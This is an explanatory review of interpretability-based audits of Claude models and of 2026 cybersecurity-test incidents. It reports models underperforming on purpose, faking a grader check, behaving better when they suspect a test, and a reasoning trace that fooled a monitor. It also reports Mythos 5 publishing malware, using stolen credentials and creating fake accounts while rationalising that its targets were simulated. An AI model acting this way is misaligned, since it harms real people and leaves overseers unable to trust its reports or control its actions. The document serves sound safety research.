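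None of the three studies contains a behaviour that only internals could reveal. AuditBench's models deny their behaviours but still show them in suitable conversations, the Gemma model makes its assumption when asked about weddings, and Google DeepMind's triggers were everyday features of a prompt. The backdoored models tested against matched controls come closer to such a case, because comparing weights brought up "whale" without any triggered prompt. But Diff Mining also brought up "whale" without one, and it needs only the two models' scores for possible next tokens. An auditor who can see those scores has much more information than one who sees only the written answers.

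In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to covertly favour one politician under narrow conditions. Black-box audits detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, so the result shows that the behaviour is hard to reach with prompts, but it does not show that looking inside would find it.

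Shenoy and colleagues provide a more direct test. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, on hundreds of fine-tuned versions of Llama with known behaviours, so that each version would describe its own behaviour. The auditor adds the adapter to a suspect model derived from the same Llama. This requires the suspect model's weights, but the auditor doesn't have to interpret any activations. On AuditBench, the adapter raised the agent's success rate to 59 per cent, higher than any earlier tool.

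They also tried the adapter on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and behave normally otherwise. An auditor limited to prompts would probably have to guess the cipher. With five guesses per attempt, the adapter method identified the models' willingness to comply in 58 per cent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine. Its guesses never included the cipher, so the auditor would learn that something was wrong with the model's refusals but not how to trigger it.

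Behaviours that look like ordinary weakness are also hard to detect. Two models from a UK government exercise had learned to underperform deliberately, and ten methods, some of them white-box, failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, the two models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of their answers, compared with 16 per cent for similar AuditBench models without this behaviour. The difference is suggestive, but false reports in about one answer in six would be a serious problem when auditing a single unfamiliar model.

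The adapter's false reports read as smoothly as its true ones. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) found that the adapter missed some of seven planted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The paper's own adapter, which also uses the suspect model's training data, detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved this kind of adapter by also training it on blends of the fine-tuned models, which raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

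An auditor may also want to know why a model behaves as it does, which its answers alone may never reveal. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to the open version of the model that exploits reward-model biases, its answers acknowledged 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned that it was trying to please reward models.

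## Snapshots of Claude inspected before release

When a developer inspects a real product before release, there is no planted behaviour to check the findings against. The inspection is most useful when it changes what the developer does or believes, rather than confirming what the model's behaviour has already shown.

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what was, to the company's knowledge, the first white-box audit of a frontier model before release. (A system card is the test report a developer publishes with a new model.) The audit responded to a problem with ordinary tests. As training went on, the model said more and more often that it was being tested, and models rarely misbehave after saying this. Discarding those answers and scoring the rest works only if a model always says when it has recognised a test.

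### Which latents grew

Anthropic compared the finished Sonnet 4.5 (the target) with a snapshot from early in post-training (the reference), the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that the SAE worked about equally well on others. It then ran both models on eight sets of text and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased from the reference to the target.

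Four of the sets tempt a model to misbehave. In the "honeypots", for example, the model works as a company's agent and finds an opportunity to delete or falsify records for its own benefit.

| Texts | Latent that grew most | Related latents in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Fake or suspicious content | Machine-generated text (9th) |
| Blackmail | Machine-generated text | Rationalism and AI safety (2nd), fake or suspicious content (5th), fictional content (7th) |
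| Research sabotage | Fake or suspicious content | Machine-generated text (8th) |
| Financial crimes | Sexual roleplay | Fake or suspicious content (3rd), rationalism and AI safety (9th) |
| Flattery | Explanatory and technical language | Encyclopedic and factual content (4th) |
| Ordinary chat questions | Start of the user's question | Mostly parts of the chat format |

The latent for fake or suspicious content activates on false statements and made-up terms, and the logit lens turns it into words such as "fraud". The latent for rationalism and AI safety activates on text from forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss tests of this kind. Together, the two latents suggest that the finished model represents these scenarios more strongly as invented than the early snapshot did. The honeypots give the cleanest evidence because the researchers measured the latents on the prompts alone. On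 the other three tests, the averages included the model's answers, so a latent could have risen simply because the model had written that the situation looked like a test.

Much of the rest of the honeypot list is unremarkable, including latents for fragments of words, colons in data files and JavaScript code. Hardly anything changed on ordinary web text. Some latents became less active on the honeypots, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these drops as a sign that the model's alignment really had improved.

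A second comparison used only the models' scores for the next token. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models by choosing each token with the scores

ℓ′ + α(ℓ′ − ℓ)

where ℓ′ is the target's score and ℓ the reference's. If the reference scores "test" at 2 and the target scores it at 5, setting α to 1 gives 8. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, the answers called out the honeypots as tests more often and earlier. In one scenario, the amplified model recognised a test that Sonnet 4.5 itself had not mentioned. The amplified model was also blunter, sometimes correcting a user with "Let me offer a reality check here".

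So far, the inspection's findings mostly matched the model's behaviour. Anthropic already knew that the model mentioned tests more often, and the latents showed a corresponding change. The next experiment measured something that Anthropic could not have learned from the model's answers.

### Suppressing the suspicion

The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent the model recognizing a test. Ten were SAE latents, including the four about fake, fictional, machine-generated and AI-safety text. The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from each direction at every token, which should make it treat the situation as more real.

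| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions with suppression | Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these suppressions led to misbehaviour. As a control, the team suppressed ten random latents at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions.

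In one honeypot, the model's company has been sharing confidential techniques with students, and a gap in the logging gives the model a chance to delete the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses, and in the response Anthropic published, it refused without mentioning a test. When Anthropic suppressed one of the testing directions, the model finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. An unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may therefore have contributed to the original refusal. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about whether to delete the files, which is unusual, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

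Longer scenarios run by an automated auditor gave similar results. When the team suppressed the latent for fake or suspicious content, a model managing a mine kept prioritizing production while people in nearby villages were ill from the contaminated water. Without the suppression, it had called the scenario a test and refused to take part. In most of the new failures, the model went along with harmful instructions or a leading situation. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

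Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions in 100 honeypots, but some of its refusals may depend on suspecting a test. In real use it will usually have no reason to suspect one, so the score may make the model look safer than it is. The suppression experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this error. Even in the experiment's worst result, Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4, which suggests that much of the improvement over the older model is genuine.

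Suppressing the directions made the early snapshot misbehave much more often, in some cases more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. The same treatment affected the finished model less, so later training must have improved its behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

These directions appear to have little influence when the model isn't being steered. Anthropic sampled 1,000 honeypot answers from the early snapshot without steering. Among the answers that never mentioned a test, the four latents predicted which ones were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The directions might also combine the idea of a test with the idea of good conduct, so removing one would remove the other. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the sentence pairs don't mention right or wrong.

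The effect does not require deceit either, since recognising a test may make the model's ethical principles more salient. Comparing the snapshots turned up no latents for deception or secrecy, although Anthropic warns that this does not rule them out. The company released the model and judged it very likely to be among the most trustworthy so far. The audit changed how much Anthropic could rely on the test scores, and the company concluded that it needed more realistic tests.

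### Turning an activation into text and back

An auditor using an SAE can read only the features in its dictionary, and somebody has to label them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models built from the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Each round of training has four steps.

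1. Record the target's activation h at one layer, typically two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a token, and have the verbaliser write a description z.
3. Give z, without h, to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

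The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Suppose the fine-tuned toy model from the first section has the activation (3, 3), and the verbaliser describes it as "a voyage at sea". If the reconstructor turns this into (3, 2), the error is 1. If it turns "a voyage at sea, with whales" into (3, 3), the error is 0, so training favours the fuller description. But the two networks could just as well have learned to use the word "bread" for the whale direction. "A voyage at sea, with bread" would then also give (3, 3) and earn the same reward, so the training loop does not require the description to be true, or even readable.

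The words get their meaning mainly from how training begins. Copies of the target produce nonsense at first, because they have never received an activation in place of a token. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many unfinished texts and asked what a language model would be thinking about where each one stops. They trained both networks on these guesses, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to 0.6 to 0.8, with a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable.

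*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an NLA's descriptions depend heavily on the guesses it starts from. An NLA for a small Qwen model that started from entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as accurately as one that started from plausible ones, but 99.3 per cent of the statements it produced were implausible. Accurate reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

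### How the team checked the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first looked for a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did only slightly worse. So the information is in the text's meaning, not its exact wording. These tests would not necessarily expose the "bread" problem, since a wrong word used consistently could survive translation.

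They also used texts where they could predict what an activation should contain. The descriptions recovered more of this information as training went on, though the gain was sometimes small. On one classification test, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

False statements remained common in the descriptions throughout training. For a text about Korean history, one description cited a historical work that the text never mentioned. Statements were more often true when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, so the team gives those statements more weight. But these patterns come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check, and may not hold for statements about what the model is going to do or why.

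To test these descriptions, the researchers edited them and used the edited versions to steer the model. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it would rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor to get two activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

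In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit changed the model's apparent reason rather than the word it was about to write. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

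### Two findings from the Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs in two investigations during its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. An NLA is applied to one model at a time, so neither investigation needed a reference model. Both began with odd behaviour by the model.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have caused the switch, because the descriptions already referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. In five conversations, each ending in a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

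The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The model's behaviour had already revealed the fault, but the descriptions led the team to a likely cause in data that the developers control. This result is more practical than most in this field, and the faulty examples are evidence for it that doesn't depend on the NLA.

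The second case looked more serious. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. An auditor reading only the answer might suspect that the model was deliberately hiding the tool's output.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and then used its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it wrote the wrong report. The team interprets this as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to mislead. As a check, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to an answer. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and this earlier result influenced the final answer more than the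 tool's output did.

The check confirms where the number came from. It is weaker evidence about intent, because the case against a plan to deceive rests mainly on the absence of one from the descriptions. The finding changed the diagnosis of a known fault, but the user still got a report that left out what the tool had returned.

### Recognising a test without saying so

NLAs gave Anthropic another way to look for unspoken evaluation awareness. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. It declined to do so, and its written reasoning in the example never mentioned a test, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

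To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of answers counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Of 50 real coding sessions inside Anthropic, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

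Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the team checked that the measure changed as expected. Steering towards a known direction for testing raised it, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were too small to mean much.

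The percentages are useful only for comparison. The rule that one token out of 50 is enough to count is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the measure also came out lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because the random tokens often missed the relevant passage. Even so, the results add information, since an auditor who relied on the model's written remarks would have concluded that it recognised almost none of these tests.

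### Another audit of the hidden objective

Nobody knows the right answer in advance in a real audit, so the team also tested NLAs on a model whose odd behavior had a known cause, the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward-model biases. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could identify the cause using only an NLA and chats with the model. It would typically ask for a recipe, notice the chocolate in it, and find NLA descriptions of this as an instance of known reward-model biases. The human team that could only send prompts did not find the cause.

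NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. They didn't help agents that could search only the pretraining data, where a query for "reward model" found the planted documents almost immediately. SAEs trained without those documents didn't reliably help in any condition.

Some of the choices favoured the NLA. The team extended an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from internals, after finding that the old rule undervalued it. The layer also mattered, because explanations from an NLA trained at two thirds of the model's depth mentioned specific biases but never connected them with reward models. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model organism, which had learned about the biases from the planted documents, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation it was describing. An auditor could still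 use such a lead, but it would not show what the target was computing when it added the chocolate.

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so auditing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens takes an impractical amount of compute. Agents that work for hours can easily produce longer transcripts than that.

### Internals in the system cards of 2026

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026, has a section on white-box analysis. *Section 4b*, from an unofficial summary of the card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during post-training and monitored SAE latents for deception, cheating on tasks, distress and evaluation awareness. With this system, inspection happens during training instead of as a single check near release.

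The model sometimes took reckless actions to complete a task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same summary, reports that the model published a user's confidential code and stopped everyone's evaluations when asked to stop one. Latents for concealment and strategic manipulation were active during such episodes. The actions were visible without inspecting the model's internals, but the latents help show whether they were innocent mistakes. In June, Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Mythos 5's internals indicate awareness that such actions are transgressive.

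An example from Mythos Preview's training gives the same kind of evidence. The model had to write a script without using macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA described this as a trick to mislead the task's grader. A careful reader could have found the false line in the output, but the NLA's description also gave a motive for it.

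Evaluation awareness appears repeatedly in the cards. *Evaluation Awareness*, also from the unofficial summary, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

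For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts that reached this level:

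| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 29 per cent for Mythos Preview is not comparable with the later figures, because it includes cases where the awareness may have made no difference. The later figures are in one way more worrying, since they cover only cases where the awareness seems to have affected what the model did. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Without that, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good test results. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 at least attempted such an estimate.

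### How much the risk reports rely on it

Anthropic's risk reports combine the evidence about a model into an overall judgment. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview in April, rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own actions as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The evidence included behavioural tests, monitoring of the training data, use of the model inside the company and experience with its predecessors. Anthropic argued that earlier models could not hide bad goals for long, and said it was "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of white-box investigation. In that argument, inspection supports a conclusion Anthropic had already reached on other grounds.

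Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to think that no severe and widespread misalignment has gone unnoticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the behavioural tests on which the assessment partly depends.

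In August, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from very low to low, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating in September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Anthropic attributes that uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The checks before release had not predicted those incidents.

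## What Claude believed during the break-ins of 2026

The incidents took place in cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but in four cases Claude models did have access and attacked real organisations' systems. Complete transcripts show what the models did. It is less clear whether they believed that their targets were simulated. Here, "believed" means only that they treated this as true when choosing what to do. If they did, the main fault was in the test environment, but if the belief was a convenient excuse, there was also a fault in the models.

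Each test was a game of capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". An outside partner had built the exercises, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop released versions from carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes what happened:

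- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model broke into a neighbouring system after its own target had shut down. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine.
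- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which real machines installed.

The Mythos 5 run worried Anthropic most. The model reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881, using credentials it had found in the exercise. It had read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package, which did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to publish a package under that name to steal the credentials of anyone who installed it.

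Signing up for PyPI took most of the run. The model needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy one. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all of them probably run by security firms that scan new software. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

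When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to have attacked real targets believing they were simulated. In September, it withdrew this reading and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified its actions. It does not accuse the model of lying, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

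### The written reasoning

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It sometimes noticed evidence against this and then explained it away. At action 81, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, it treated them as part of a realistic exercise.

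Five times, the model saw signs that a system was real and noted that its next step would work either way. This could reflect indifference, but the model was not considering a harmful action in any of the five cases. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The research model used about 50,000 tokens on such tests but reached the wrong conclusion.

The written reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors as well as the people who wrote the July account. Anthropic replayed the run to the monitor, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

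### Fresh copies without the context

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated only three outputs, about 1 per cent, as such evidence in its reasoning. It attributed 72 per cent to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

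Mythos 5 was therefore able to recognise signs of a real system, but the difference between 79 and 1 per cent overstates its bias. The researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. The copies also had not been told that there was no internet access, and outputs from a good simulation look real when seen alone. A model told it has no internet access can reasonably start out sceptical that a system is real, but keeping that view for more than 1,800 further actions is much harder to justify.

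The same test on the research model gave a smaller gap. Its copies judged 66 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system, compared with 31 per cent in the original reasoning. That comparison covered only the period when the model was actively considering the question, which accounts for part of the difference.

### Interrupting the run with questions

The researchers also cut off the transcript at many points and inserted a question from a human about whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Evidence of real effects accumulated during the run, so an unbiased model should have said yes more often over time. Mythos 5 instead acknowledged a possible effect less often, in about 88 per cent of answers shortly after it decided to publish the package, about 15 per cent by action 250, and almost none when it published.

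The rate jumped back to about 40 per cent after a compaction, which replaces the model's long history with a summary so that it can continue working. The model's situation had not changed, which suggests that the accumulated history was influencing the answers.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when it was told its answers would remain private (27 per cent of answers) than it did ordinarily (13 per cent). When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases, saying it was certain the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent of cases. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent.

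Anthropic argues that these contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of the model's beliefs. The model may not have lied deliberately, though. The researchers found that rewording a question could change the answer, so the model may have had no stable belief to report.

### Rerunning the attack with different evidence

The questions measure what the model would say. To test whether its stated belief affected what it did, the researchers reran the model from action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan. They edited the preceding output to make the system look more real or more simulated, then let the model continue for five turns.

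When signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, were added, the model noted that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent without the edit. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns, the same as without the edit. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. This result is better evidence against the July reading than anything the model wrote about itself.

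When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22 per cent of reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So the model took some account of whether its targets were real, but it acted as though it could continue unless it was certain they were.

A reminder to stay within the task's scope worked best when it was recent:

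| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reasoning. The effect limits the method too, because a rerun from action 67 includes everything the model had already done. The model may be continuing an established pattern instead of making a new decision.

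Other models responded to different evidence. Opus 4.7 usually said that its target was a real company but that it had permission to attack, and its behaviour evidently depended on the belief about permission. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed what it did. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share of reruns in which it engaged with the target from 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A direct prohibition from the user reduced the share to zero.

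### What the activations showed

The last line of evidence came from Mythos 5's activations. Anthropic's researchers used two tools to look for passages in which the activations seemed to conflict with the text the model was writing. They did not compare the activations with those of another model.

The first was the template lens, or T-lens. The template for a word such as "probably" is the average of the activations just before each appearance of that word in a large body of text. The lens measures how closely an activation from the run resembles this average. A high score means the model was in a state like the one that usually comes before "probably", even if it wrote something else.

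The researchers applied the lens to sentences in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. The lens detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6 per cent of token positions, although the generated text contained no hedging. The rate in a matched control was 8.2 per cent, so most of the signal was also present there. The control was presumably comparable text, not a second model as in the backdoor experiments. The words also don't show what the uncertainty was about. It could have concerned a detail of the simulation, such as whether it included a text-message service, and not whether the environment was simulated.

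The second tool was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short description. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. At 44 of them (19 per cent), the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real. The researchers checked that the surrounding text did not use the word "real" or question the simulation, because the descriptions could otherwise have reflected that text. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a "real Stripe Checkout page".

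The descriptions are also ambiguous. In that example, a "real" checkout page could be one that isn't simulated, or just one that loaded properly instead of returning an error. Anthropic gives no comparison rate for this measure, such as how often an NLA uses "real" for systems that are simulated. NLAs also invent details, as the earlier tests showed.

The researchers then applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. They counted an answer as showing rationalisation if at least ten of its tokens had descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" in at least three of five NLA readings. Only 103 answers, or 4 per cent, met this standard. Anthropic points out that even these may not show rationalisation, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and the NLA may only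 have been describing that text.

For these reasons, Anthropic says the activations only "weakly" suggest a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. It considers the results inconclusive on their own, but gives them some weight because they support the same conclusion as the answers to questions.

The research model's results are evidence that NLAs do not regularly produce the word "real" when a model discusses simulations. This model had also written at length that the internet was simulated, but the same kind of analysis found no unspoken belief in its reasoning that the environment was real. The analysis did find signs of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real and was looking for reasons to carry on. The contrast between the models also fits their answers, because the research model at least partly conceded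 its bias every time the researchers confronted it.

The internals therefore added evidence of a possible unspoken doubt at particular moments, which neither the text nor the reruns could have shown. Even without them, the fresh copies, the contradictory answers and the edited reruns would have been enough to reject the July account. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. Activations and reruns are more uncertain, but they are useful checks because, unlike the written reasoning and answers, they don't depend on the model reporting its own reasons accurately.

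### A separate attack in the UK government's tests

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in July, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions had mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, so the exercise was very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules.

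In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. In August, AISI was still unsure how much the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

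Two months later, AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The investigators took the summary that the model received after a compaction and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In one group of reruns they had the model continue the task with simulated tools, and in another they asked it about its situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With 16, it still attacked in all 25 reruns. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in three of 25.

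This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's result, where one explicit line always stopped the original plan. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put the line in the latest tool output, while AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. The scope reminders had already shown that information quickly loses its effect as it gets older.

AISI's evidence came mainly from reasoning, answers and actions, and it too concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". It listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, relied on the project having a file of instructions for Claude, which many human programmers keep because they use Claude as an assistant. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Less capable Anthropic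 models made fewer of them, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations also built simulated exercises to test other models. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious software. AISI's figures cover only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
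|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both sets of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the October reports differ on why Mythos 5's successors did better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the models were aware of being evaluated.

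The September assessment contains direct evidence for the training explanation. Anthropic had developed exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and another with none. It released the second version, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers resumed training from a midway snapshot with a wider set of these exercises. Biased reasoning averaged 2.8 in the resulting model and 4.1 in the released Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

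Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may therefore have behaved better because they suspected a test, though the study doesn't rule out better training. But a model that suspects its targets are simulated can behave worse, because attacking them then seems harmless. In Anthropic's exercises, every model that took a severely harmful action had first described its surroundings as fake in some way.

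Both explanations could be true, because training on impossible tasks could make a model more willing to stop and also teach it to recognise such tasks as tests. Anthropic's experiment measured the benefit in simulated scenarios, so it can't separate these effects. To help separate them, researchers could suppress the internal directions for recognising a test, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the newer models start attacking again.

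### What the checks before release missed

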